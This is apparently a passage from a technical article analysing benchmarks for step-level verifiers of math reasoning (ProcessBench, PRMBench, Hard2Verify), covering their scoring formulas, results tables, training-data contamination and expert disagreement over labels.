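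A verifier that approves everything would score about 46 on PRMBench, rather than zero as on ProcessBench, because 84% of the steps are correct.

This also affects the score expected from random guessing. Song and colleagues list that score as 50.0, with 50% accuracy on both correct and wrong steps, but by their formula a coin flip on every step would score only about 43. A random guesser would need to flag about 16% of the steps, the share that are actually wrong, to score 50. Math-Shepherd's PRM scores 47.0, below the listed 50.0, but it does slightly better than a coin flip on both kinds of step, with 51.5% accuracy on correct steps and 61.1% on wrong ones.

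The share of wrong steps also affects comparisons between test sets. Song and colleagues built a second set, PRMBench-STEM, with problems in physics, chemistry and biology, where about 37% of the steps are wrong. If Math-Shepherd's PRM kept the same accuracies, this difference alone would raise its score from 47 to about 55. Its actual scores on PRMBench-STEM are between 52.5 and 53.5. The different mix of steps makes it unreliable to compare a PRM's scores on the two sets. Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs do worse on the science problems, where the average PRM scores about two points lower, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores higher there than on mathematics, between 71.1 and 73.7.

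### Results

Song and colleagues tested 25 models. The table shows some of them, with each model's overall score and its separate accuracies on correct and wrong steps.

| Verifier | Type | Simplicity | Soundness | PRMScore | Correct steps approved (%) | Wrong steps flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | people | 81.0 | 84.3 | 83.8 | – | – |
| Gemini-2.0-thinking | critic | 66.2 | 71.8 | 68.8 | 89.0 | 49.8 |
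| o1-mini | critic | 64.6 | 72.1 | 68.8 | 86.9 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 54.6 | 73.9 | 68.2 | 93.8 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | critic | 62.9 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | critic | 59.7 | 70.9 | 66.8 | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 52.1 | 71.0 | 65.5 | 95.4 | 30.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 59.6 | 68.5 | 65.1 | 88.5 | 42.7 |
| ReasonEval-7B | PRM | 55.6 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 95.5 | 21.2 |
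| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 47.1 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 61.1 |

The human score comes from three volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent, who judged 50 cases from each category, 450 in all. Each volunteer judged three categories, so each category's score depends on one person. The error-free category also makes up a ninth of the sample but less than 3% of the full benchmark. The volunteers' 15-point lead over the best models is too large for these limitations to explain, but it isn't precise to a fraction of a point.

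The order of the leading models is much less certain. To save money, Song and colleagues ran o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 cases, which contained roughly 800 wrong steps in total. The choice of prompt also matters. The critics' prompts included two worked examples, but GPT-4o's score rose from 66.8 to 68.1 without them, which would put it level with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Gemini-2.0-thinking lost a point when its examples were removed.

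A PRM can get a good PRMScore despite a strong bias towards approving steps. ReasonEval-7B approves 95.5% of the correct steps but flags only 21.2% of the wrong ones. For a PRM from the RLHFlow project, built on DeepSeek data, the figures are 95.0% and 13.0%. The average PRM approves 82.4% of the correct steps and flags 35.5% of the wrong ones. The three proprietary critics in the table flag about half or more of the wrong steps, but they also flag more correct ones, so Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B nearly matches their scores despite missing three in five wrong steps.

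Prerequisite errors are difficult for both PRMs and critics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flags 24.1% of the wrong steps in this category, and GPT-4o flags 34.7%. These errors are probably hard to detect because a missing condition doesn't produce a false calculation. In the square root example, each later step follows from the equation before it, and a verifier has to keep track of the condition that x can't be less than 3. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B does better on overconfident errors, flagging 64.1% of them. These errors occur late, at step 11 on average, and may stand out from the rest of the solution.

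Math-Shepherd's PRM and ReasonEval-7B detect errors better the later they occur in a solution, while GPT-4o and Gemini are fairly steady across positions. Training may contribute to this, since a PRM whose training labels stop at the first error is trained on few wrong steps near the beginning of a solution.

PRM scores rose quickly after the first results, in which ReasonEval-34B was the best PRM with 60.5. The revised paper added DeepSeek-R1 and three PRMs that scored above 65: the two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models and Pure-PRM-7B. In September 2025 the PRMBench leaderboard still omitted these models and listed ReasonEval-34B as the top PRM. All the models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so the gap to the human score is for models of that period.

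### Why Skywork-PRM-7B has two scores

The leaderboard also gives Skywork-PRM-7B a score of 36.2, the second-lowest of all, but the main results in the revised paper give it 65.1. The paper contains both scores, and its analysis of bias still uses the older result, in which the PRM approves 30.1% of the correct steps and flags 79.7% of the wrong ones. In the revised result, it approves 88.5% of the correct steps and flags 42.7% of the wrong ones.

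The most likely explanation is a change in the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes a PRM approve more steps of both kinds, as happened here. Zheng and colleagues had already found that Skywork's scores have no obvious cut-off. The smaller Skywork-PRM-1.5B changed in the same way, from 31.7 to 61.1.

The paper was only partly corrected. The detailed results for four categories, including empirical soundness and deception resistance, still show the old values. The text also still cites Skywork-PRM-7B as a PRM that tends to reject steps, although in the revised figures it tends to approve them, like most of the others.

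The same problem seems to affect *Socratic-PRMBench*, which evaluated its PRMs with PRMBench's software. Skywork-PRM-7B flags 93.0% of the wrong steps but approves only 22.7% of the correct ones, and comes last with a score of 43.6. It did respectably on ProcessBench, where the testers fitted a threshold, so its low score here probably reflects the threshold used more than its ability to tell good steps from bad.

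### Planted and natural errors

Planting errors lets a benchmark include as many examples of a rare mistake as it needs, and each flawed solution has a correct original to compare it with. It doesn't require experts to search olympiad-level reasoning for faults, which ProcessBench did. The method also transfers easily to new subjects, as PRMBench-STEM shows.

The equal numbers are also a weakness. PRMBench has as many cases of circular reasoning as of contradictions between steps, however often each occurs in real solutions. Its overall score therefore doesn't estimate how many errors a verifier would catch in a policy model's output. ProcessBench comes closer because its errors occurred naturally, though only in solutions written by 2024 models.

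GPT-4o inserted the planted errors into solutions written by a different model, which may also make them easier to detect. A verifier could respond to the change in style rather than to faulty reasoning. In the lire problem, for example, the overconfident error begins with a statement that the earlier result was a miscalculation. A fair control would have GPT-4o rewrite correct steps without changing their meaning, then measure how often verifiers flag them. The multi-solution category isn't such a control, because QwQ wrote those solutions in full.

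Some verifiers that score far apart on ProcessBench score almost the same on PRMBench. On ProcessBench's MATH subset, o1-mini leads GPT-4o by 25 points. On PRMBench it leads by only two points overall, and by about one on soundness, which doesn't test for redundancy. Skywork-PRM-7B trails Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 24 points on the same MATH subset, but by less than half a point on PRMBench. Planted errors may take less mathematical reasoning to detect, which would reduce the advantage of stronger models. The benchmarks also use different metrics and labelling rules, and mistakes in PRMBench's labels would lower a strong verifier's score most. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

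GPT-4o might also have an advantage on PRMBench because it wrote the errors. *Socratic-PRMBench* offers some evidence against a large advantage. GPT-4o planted the errors in that benchmark too, but scored 70.8, the lowest of the five critics, while o3-mini scored the highest at 75.7.

*Socratic-PRMBench* takes its test problems from GSM8K, Omni-MATH, OlympiadBench and MathBench, not from PRMBench, MATH or PRM800K. ProcessBench also uses the first three sources. From MathBench, the team kept only applied problems at high-school or university level. MATH contributes only indirectly, through the training of the model that wrote the benchmark's solutions. The team took 19,000 examples from a hard part of MATH and from a dataset called Open-o1, had GPT-4o rewrite their solutions in a fixed format, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the results.

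In this format, each step has a label for the kind of reasoning it performs. There are six kinds:

- transformation, which restates the problem
- decomposition, which divides it into parts
- regather, which collects the relevant facts and principles
- deduction, which draws a conclusion from a premise
- verification, which checks earlier steps
- integration, which combines the results

The team kept solutions whose final answers were right and whose steps GPT-4o judged correct. GPT-4o then introduced one of 20 types of error into each. Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered out unsuitable cases. The remaining 2,995 solutions have an average of 8.7 steps, 3.0 of them wrong. Three people checked a tenth of the data, and Gemini's judgments matched theirs 93.3% of the time.

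Some of PRMBench's findings recur with these new problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was the best PRM, with a score of 68.0, but it was again biased towards approval. It approved 90.8% of the correct steps and flagged 42.9% of the wrong ones. Redundancy was again among the hardest faults to detect. The Qwen PRM scored close to 80 on integration but below 60 on decomposition, where errors come early and can affect everything after them. It tended to predict errors later in the solution than they occurred, while Math-Shepherd's PRM tended to raise false alarms too early.

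*Socratic-PRMBench* mistakenly attributes the Qwen model's lead over Math-Shepherd's PRM to PRM800K's human labels. The Qwen team trained a different PRM on those labels. The agreement between the two benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it would be if a person or a different model had planted the errors, because both sets reflect the kinds of mistakes GPT-4o generates.

Benchmark builders can also collect errors that models make on their own and use language models to check the labels. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) does this for agents that use software tools. Each case pairs a correct action with a plausible wrong one, and several language models check the pair to reduce labelling errors. Some cases isolate a single wrong action, and others come from complete runs in which an agent failed over several steps. A similar approach in mathematics would preserve the mistakes models make and need fewer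 experts than ProcessBench, but its labels would depend on how well the checking models judge each step.

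## Overlap between the benchmarks and the data that models train on

A verifier's high benchmark score can reflect skill at judging steps or exposure to part of the test during training. ProcessBench and PRMBench both reuse public material, and most PRMs start from language models trained on large amounts of web text. Test material can reach a verifier by four routes.

| Route | What the training data and the test share | Main example |
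|---|---|---|
| Problem overlap | The problem | A PRM trained on PRM800K and tested on ProcessBench's MATH subset |
| Solution overlap | Some or all of the solution's text | A PRM trained on PRM800K and tested on PRMBench |
| Shared generator family | The models that wrote the solutions | Qwen's PRMs, tested on ProcessBench |
| Pretraining exposure | Problems or answers that the base model saw before any verifier training | A verifier built on a model that has memorised parts of MATH |

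### Problem overlap

PRM800K's training set includes 4,500 of the 5,000 problems in MATH's official test set, and Zheng and colleagues took ProcessBench's MATH problems from the same test set. If they sampled evenly, about 90% of the 1,000 MATH cases use a problem that is also in PRM800K's training set. This is an estimate from those proportions, not a count of matching problems. The other three subsets come from elsewhere, so the share across all 3,400 cases would be about 26%.

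A developer who trains a PRM on PRM800K and holds out MATH-500 has followed OpenAI's split correctly and can test the PRM fairly on MATH-500, but can easily miss that ProcessBench's MATH subset is not a fair test. By the same arithmetic, only about one in ten of that subset's problems belongs to MATH-500.

PRM800K has about six labelled solutions per training problem on average, and fewer than one of the six reaches the right answer. From the overlapping problems, a PRM therefore mostly learns how a sound attempt begins and where GPT-4 tended to go wrong, rather than a complete correct solution. That could still help it judge a new solution to the same problem, particularly if the Qwen and Llama models in ProcessBench make the same mistakes as GPT-4.

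Zheng and colleagues removed the shared problems from PRM800K before they trained their own PRM on it. Zhang and colleagues also report deduplicating PRM800K against the test set, which left about 265,000 samples. This removes little training data, since 900 problems are only 7.5% of the 12,000 in PRM800K. It is also fairly easy, because both datasets copy their problems from MATH and a program can match the text. Training on labelled solutions to the test problems therefore did not contribute to the PRM's score of 62.6 on the MATH subset. Measuring how much the overlap would have added to the score would require training a second PRM in the same way without the removal.

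It is less clear whether the developers of other PRMs took this precaution. Zhang and colleagues describe no such check for the roughly 500,000 problems used to train their stronger models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Their account of the training data doesn't establish whether any of those problems are also in ProcessBench.

The overlap can also extend beyond MATH. The method in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* derives its adjustments to a model's activations from ActPRM, a set of 663,000 examples based on NuminaMath-1.5, a large collection of competition problems. ProcessBench's olympiad subsets also consist of public competition problems, so some problems could appear in both ActPRM and ProcessBench unless the developers filtered them out. ActPRM's step labels come partly from an ensemble of PRMs. If any of those PRMs trained on ProcessBench problems, its labels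 could carry some information from that training into ActPRM.

### Solution overlap

ProcessBench has little risk of solution overlap with PRM800K, because Qwen and Llama models wrote its solutions and GPT-4 wrote those in PRM800K. The risk is high for PRMBench, because Song and colleagues built it from PRM800K solutions. A PRM trained on PRM800K may therefore be tested on GPT-4o's flawed version of a solution from its training data in which every step was labelled correct. Only about two of the thirteen steps in the flawed version are wrong, and much of the remaining text may be unchanged.

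This familiarity could raise the PRM's benchmark score. If the PRM has memorized the original solution to the lire problem, the only unfamiliar step is the one GPT-4o added about a transaction fee. The PRM could give that step a low score just because it is unfamiliar, without checking whether the problem mentions a fee. The familiar steps would keep their high scores, so the PRM would do better on both correct and wrong steps.

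Familiarity with the original solutions could also lower a PRM's score. Some planted errors change very little text, as when x² = x + 1 becomes x² = x − 1, and a PRM that has learned to rate the original solution as correct may rate the altered one as correct too. The labels conflict most directly where GPT-4o changed the problem but left a step unchanged, because the same step could then be correct in PRM800K and wrong in PRMBench.

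The published scores show that exposure isn't enough for a good result. Llemma-PRM800k-7B, which trained on PRM800K, scores 52.0 on PRMBench, compared with an average of 57.7 for all the PRMs Song and colleagues tested. Llemma-MetaMath-7B, a PRM from the same family with different training data, scores 50.5. The PRM trained on PRM800K is ahead in six of the nine categories, by at most 4.5 points. Even this small lead may come from the quality of the human labels rather than from exposure to the text.

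A high score doesn't require exposure either. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 68.2, and Zhang and colleagues trained it on solutions written by Qwen models.

None of this shows that solution overlap is harmless, since Llemma-PRM800k-7B might have scored higher, or even lower, on unfamiliar solutions. PRMBench allows a better test. Some of its cases derive from PRM800K's training set and others from PRM800K's test set, so a tester could compare a PRM's accuracy on the two groups. The test set covers only 500 problems, so there may be too few cases for a precise comparison within each error category, but an overall comparison should be possible.

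### Shared generators

Eight of the twelve models used to generate ProcessBench's solutions are Qwen models, and they generated 2,334 of the 3,400 solutions (69%), according to the published counts for each generator. Qwen's own PRMs trained almost entirely on data from the same family. Zhang and colleagues sampled the training solutions from Qwen2-Math-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models, used Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models to complete them for the Monte Carlo labels, and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge and filter the results.

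Two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, generated some of the training solutions and 768 of ProcessBench's solutions (23%). Qwen's two PRMs also started from these models. A related model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, divided every ProcessBench solution into steps by inserting line breaks.

This training fits a PRM to the phrasing, step length and typical mistakes of the models whose solutions it will score. It may do worse on solutions from an unrelated model, so its ProcessBench score could overstate how well it would work with a different policy model.

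A PRM could also be worse at detecting errors in solutions written by the model it was built from. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct writes a false identity because it assigns it a high probability, a PRM built from that model may score the identity as correct.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of training data suggests that training on Qwen-written solutions doesn't by itself give a PRM a large advantage. Three PRMs started from the same Qwen model, and the one trained on GPT-4's solutions in PRM800K beat the two trained on Qwen-written solutions. PRM800K's human labels are probably better, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of which model wrote the solutions, but any benefit from familiar solutions was too small to make up for the difference in labels.

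*Hard2Verify*, the later benchmark of olympiad-level solutions, allows a similar check on critics. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of its 200 solutions but scored only 60.4 when judging the steps in the whole set. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 64.0, although no Qwen model wrote any of the solutions.

ProcessBench records which model wrote each solution, so a more direct test could compare a Qwen PRM's accuracy on the 2,334 Qwen solutions with its accuracy on the 1,066 Llama solutions. The two groups differ in difficulty, so the test would also need a verifier from an unrelated family as a reference. If the Qwen PRM's advantage over that verifier were much larger on the Qwen solutions, familiarity would be a likely reason.

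Training and testing are more closely linked when a model supplies the labels for both. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls a test circular when the same family of judges provides the training reward and the final evaluation. ProcessBench avoids this because human experts decided where the errors are. PRMBench is more exposed because GPT-4o wrote both the errors and the labels. If a PRM were trained on GPT-4o's judgements, PRMBench would partly measure how well it had learned to reproduce GPT-4o's judgements about errors.

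### Pretraining exposure

Removing shared problems from a PRM's training data doesn't remove them from the data its base model was trained on. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI thought it likely that some MATH test problems were in their models' pretraining data, because people discuss the problems on several websites. They filtered the extra mathematical text they trained on by stripping out the formatting commands and searching for matching word sequences. They gave no strong guarantee that this had worked, since such a search can miss reworded problems.

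"Let's Verify Step by Step" also argues that contamination would affect all its methods similarly and so leave the comparison mostly intact. This is reasonable for the paper's experiments, in which every large model started from the same base model. The argument is weaker for a benchmark table that compares PRMs built on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, which may have seen different amounts of MATH.

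In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of each problem and checked whether they could supply the rest. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact question from MATH-500, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

The next table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word when given the first 60% of the problem's text. The models always output the most probable next token.

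| Problem set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two AIME rows are the most useful control because they come from the same competition in consecutive years. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 but none of the 30 from 2025, when the competition took place after the Qwen2.5 models had come out. Problems of similar style and difficulty are therefore too unpredictable to complete by guessing. Guessing works more often when only the last fifth of the text is missing. Even Llama-3.1-8B then completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems and three of the 30 from AIME 2025.

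Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also answer many questions from only part of their text. It correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given 60% of the text, and 41.2% when given 40%. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 2.4% when given 60%. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's figure fell to 2.0%. Many of Qwen's MATH-500 responses contained a coherent chain of reasoning, which led Wu and colleagues to suggest that the training data included worked solutions as well as problems. They report similar results for the Qwen3 models.

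These results are relevant to ProcessBench. OpenAI chose MATH-500 at random from MATH's test set, so the other 4,500 test problems are similar in content, though they may appear somewhat less often in training data because MATH-500 circulates separately as a benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, from which the Qwen team built most of its 7-billion-parameter PRMs. The PRM trained on the decontaminated PRM800K started from a model that had probably already been trained on many of the test problems.

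Wu and colleagues set out to explain why random rewards in reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. Each answer had a 50% chance of being rewarded, whether or not it was correct. To test whether memorisation was the cause, they generated new arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps and trained the Qwen model on the 5-step and 10-step sets. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement on these problems, which they took as evidence that random rewards had merely helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

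This experiment is weaker evidence of memorisation than the completion test. The new problems are long calculations with decimal answers, so they differ from MATH problems in many ways besides being new, and the researchers also had to give partial credit for close answers. Shao and colleagues, who had reported the effect earlier, attributed it to reasoning habits that Qwen already had, such as writing code. Wu and colleagues reply that Qwen's answers to MATH-500 changed much less during training than its answers to the new problems, as would happen if it were recalling the MATH-500 answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) follows up by examining how such training activates memorised shortcuts. The completion results alone are enough to show that Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500, whatever explains the effect of the random rewards.

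### How much recall could help a verifier

A verifier that had memorized the answer to every MATH problem in ProcessBench but couldn't check steps would have an F1 of about 21. Suppose it accepts every solution with the right final answer. It then accepts all 406 correct solutions, but also the 94 flawed ones that end correctly. It rejects the other 500 solutions because their final answers are wrong, but has to pick the location of the error at random. These solutions have about seven steps, so it picks the right one in roughly 70 cases, which makes its accuracy on the 594 flawed solutions about 12%.

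Guessing only among the early steps, where most errors in MATH solutions occur, might raise this to nearly 30, about the same as Math-Shepherd's PRM. If the verifier could also find the exact step containing the error in all 500 cases, its F1 would be 91, so perfect recall of the answers alone would give it less than a third of that score.

Memorising a whole worked solution could help a verifier much more, because it could compare that solution with the one it is checking and look for the first step where they disagree. This works best when both solutions take the same approach. ProcessBench's expert annotators found a reference solution useful for olympiad problems, and a model that has memorised one might benefit in the same way.

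A model that has seen a benchmark's problems in training can still be poor at finding errors in solutions to them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted as a critic, scored 25.7 on ProcessBench's MATH subset, even with a vote over eight answers, although its base version could complete more than half of the truncated MATH-500 problems. After training on PRM800K, the same model scored 62.6. The training may have taught it to check steps, or to use what it had already learned about the problems.

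Having the answer can make a model worse at judging steps, as it did for the labelling model in *ScalePRM*. A verifier that has memorized the answers may likewise be more likely to wrongly approve the 94 MATH solutions that reach the right answer but contain an error.

No one appears to have directly tested how much recall helps a verifier, but the existing tools would allow it. A researcher could apply the completion test to the problems in ProcessBench's MATH subset and divide them into those the base model can complete and those it can't. MATH assigns each problem a difficulty level, so the researcher could compare the verifier's F1 on the two groups within each level. Testing a Llama-based verifier on the same groups would show whether the problems Qwen can complete are also easier to check.

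### Harder problems as a control

A simpler check is to compare a PRM's scores on ProcessBench's three subsets of competition problems: MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. If the PRM has an unfair advantage on MATH, it should score lower on the other two. The PRM trained on PRM800K does score lower on them.

Difficulty alone could explain this. The olympiad problems need more advanced mathematics, and their flawed solutions are longer, averaging nearly nine steps compared with 6.8 for MATH. The olympiad subsets also contain many more solutions that reach the right answer but include wrong steps, which are harder to detect. These subsets are not free of contamination either, since both have been public since 2024 and draw on older competitions.

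Some verifiers' scores fall much more than others', as the next table shows. Its last column is the MATH score minus the average of the two olympiad scores.

| Verifier | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Monte Carlo labels (860,000 solutions) | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K's human labels | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 15.1 |
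| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as a critic | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as a critic | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 8.4 |

The size of the fall can't be used to measure how much a verifier remembers. The three 7-billion-parameter PRMs started from the same model, so they had the same pretraining exposure to MATH. Their scores still fall by between 10.7 and 27.7 points, and the differences must come from their later training. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also falls about as far as the PRM trained on PRM800K, although the one Llama model in Wu and colleagues' completion test showed little sign of having memorised MATH.

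The table contains one piece of evidence that what a PRM learns can carry over to problems outside its training set. PRM800K covers only MATH problems, but the PRM trained on it scored more than twice as high on both olympiad subsets as the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels.

### Newer problems

A better control uses problems that didn't exist when the model was trained. Lightman and colleagues ran this control for best-of-N selection with 234 questions from AP exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and from the AMC 10 and AMC 12, all released after OpenAI had compiled its pretraining data. With 100 samples per question, the PRM chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. Memorised problems therefore don't fully explain the PRM's lead on MATH. The test had no step labels, so it couldn't show whether the PRM was finding the errors.

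*Hard2Verify* labels individual steps in solutions to newer problems. Its 80 problems come from ten olympiad-level competitions held in 2024 or later, and experts judged all 1,860 solution steps. Recall is also less useful because 78.5% of the cases are open-ended problems, such as those that ask for a proof, so there is usually no short answer to remember. The researchers put the equivalent share for ProcessBench at 10.3%.

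One of the benchmark's tasks is to identify the first wrong step or declare the solution correct, scored with the same F1 metric as ProcessBench. Several verifiers have scores on both.

| Verifier | ProcessBench average | *Hard2Verify*, first error | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 | 44.8 |
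| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 16.0 | 16.6 |

Differences in difficulty could also have caused part of these falls, so the falls don't measure how much memorisation had inflated the ProcessBench scores. The new problems are harder, the solutions have slightly more steps (about nine on average, compared with about seven), and they come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, whose mistakes are likely to be subtler than those of the 2024 models. If memorisation of MATH explained the falls, the Qwen models' scores should have fallen most, but the Llama model's did. Its two published scores on this task, a harmonic mean of 2.5 and an ordinary average of 49.4, imply that it approved nearly every correct solution and located the error in only about 1% of the flawed ones. *Hard2Verify* identifies this as the usual failure of weak verifiers,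 which mark almost every step as correct.

The comparison shows that a good ProcessBench score doesn't carry over to current olympiad proofs, but not whether memorisation or difficulty is the reason. To separate the two, a benchmark would need new problems that are no harder than the old ones. Researchers could take recent AMC and AIME problems, have the same Qwen and Llama models write the solutions, and label them by ProcessBench's rules. Wu and colleagues' completion test follows this principle by pairing AIME years, but it measures recall and problem-solving, not verification.

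New problems also become a weaker safeguard against overlap as later models are released. Wang and colleagues chose *Hard2Verify* in August 2026 partly because its problems postdate typical training cutoffs. That assumption was safer for the models of 2025 than for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after the benchmark and could have trained on the competitions' published solutions. The open-ended format still offers some protection, since a remembered proof helps less when the solution being checked uses a different approach.

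One response is to keep drawing material from new sources. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests a method that rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one, using *Hard2Verify* and ArxivMathGradingBench. The latter measures how many of the annotated errors in mathematical papers a verifier finds. New papers appear continuously, so a benchmark like this could replace its material more often than one that depends on annual competitions, if experts have time to annotate the errors.

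## Disagreement about which step is wrong

ProcessBench and PRMBench score a verifier by how often it agrees with their labels, so the scores can't be more reliable than the labels. Even a verifier that has never seen the test material can lose points unfairly if the labels are wrong or debatable. In some solutions, ProcessBench's experts can't agree on where the first error is, and in others its location depends on whether a true but useless step counts as an error.

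### How often ProcessBench's experts agreed

Zheng and colleagues assigned three experts to each solution. If the three didn't all give the same answer, the team added a fourth expert and then, if needed, a fifth, stopping as soon as three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, as in a 2–2–1 split, the team discarded the solution. It discarded about 30% of the solutions overall.

The next table shows how many experts the team needed for the solutions it kept. The last two columns compare single annotations and o1-mini's answers with the final label.

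| Solutions | Three experts (%) | Four experts (%) | Five experts (%) | Single annotations matching the label (%) | o1-mini matching the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, flawed | 66.7 | 21.3 | 12.1 | 87 | 88.9 |
| MATH, flawed | 59.4 | 24.4 | 16.2 | 84 | 83.5 |
| OlympiadBench, flawed | 52.8 | 24.1 | 23.1 | 81 | 80.2 |
| Omni-MATH, flawed | 47.8 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 79 | 74.8 |
| GSM8K, correct | 95.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 98 | 97.9 |
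| MATH, correct | 91.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 96 | 95.1 |
| OlympiadBench, correct | 85.0 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 93 | 95.6 |
| Omni-MATH, correct | 80.1 | 13.7 | 6.2 | 92 | 91.7 |

The experts agreed much more often on correct solutions, where they only had to agree that nothing was wrong. In a flawed solution with nine steps, they could place the first error at any of the nine or find no error at all. Agreement also fell as the problems got harder. The first three experts were unanimous on two thirds of the flawed GSM8K solutions but on fewer than half of those from Omni-MATH.

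These figures leave out the discarded solutions. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 solutions in the benchmark. If those 3,400 are the 70% that were kept, the experts labelled about 4,860 solutions in all, and the first three agreed on about 46% of them.

Most ProcessBench solutions seem to have a fairly clear first error (or none), with disagreement concentrated in a smaller group that experts dispute at length. If every solution were equally hard to label, so that each expert always had the same chance of giving the majority answer, a chance of 61% would produce the observed discard rate, because three out of five experts would agree about 70% of the time. But only about a third of the retained cases would then be unanimous, half the actual share.

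### What the discarded solutions would have tested

ProcessBench leaves out the disputed solutions, but a developer who uses a PRM to choose among answers or to train a model has to score every solution, including those on which five experts would split 2–2–1. A ProcessBench score measures performance on the roughly 70% of solutions on which enough experts agreed, and it may not predict performance on the rest.

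Some of the discarded solutions probably have a definite first error that was too hard for most of the experts to find. A verifier would probably do worse on these than on the retained solutions, so leaving them out raises its score. In others, the experts may disagree about the standard of proof. If a solution asserts a true lemma without proving it, one expert may call this a completeness error while another accepts it and flags a miscalculation two steps later. Discarding such a solution is reasonable because no single label would be fair.

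Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may come from especially hard problems, which would bias the benchmark towards easier ones. They report a single discard rate for all four subsets, but judging by the agreement figures, the olympiad subsets probably lost the most.

The team also discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer but in which the experts found no error. These made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from the olympiad subsets. In each, either the experts had missed a mistake or the reference answer was wrong. Because of this rule, every wrong-answer solution left in ProcessBench contains an error.

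### What reference solutions do to the labels

Seeing the reference solutions may have influenced where the experts placed the errors. If a model's solution departs from the reference at step 3 but makes its first false statement at step 5, an expert comparing the two may mark step 3. The instruction to verify the model's solution step by step was meant to prevent this, but the agreement figures can't show whether it worked. Three experts who read the same reference solution may agree because it influenced them all in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three experts working without one.

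Lightman and colleagues, by contrast, withheld reference solutions from the PRM800K labellers to avoid biasing them towards one path, but supplied the final answers because these can help labellers resolve their own misunderstandings. Withholding solutions was more practical for PRM800K because its MATH problems are easier than those in ProcessBench's olympiad subsets.

The reference solutions also give the experts an advantage over the verifiers, which normally receive only the problem and the solution to check. Some of the errors a verifier misses on Omni-MATH may therefore be ones the experts would also have missed without the reference solutions.

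### One annotation compared with the final label

The agreement shares can be converted into an estimate of how often a single expert's annotation matches the final label. Let a, b and c be the shares of cases that took three, four and five annotators. The average number of annotations per case is 3a + 4b + 5c. Exactly three of them match the label, because the team stopped as soon as three agreed. The share of matching annotations is therefore:

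3 / (3a + 4b + 5c)

This gives 3 / (3 × 0.594 + 4 × 0.244 + 5 × 0.162) = 3 / 3.568, or about 84%, for the flawed MATH solutions and about 79% for the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The table above lists the results for all groups.

It also lists o1-mini's accuracies, which Zhang and colleagues published in January 2025. They are within about two points of the single-annotation figures in seven of the eight groups, and about four points behind on the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. So by the end of 2024, a strong critic matched ProcessBench's labels nearly as often as the experts' own annotations did. A gap of two or three points between strong verifiers could easily come from how they treat disputed steps.

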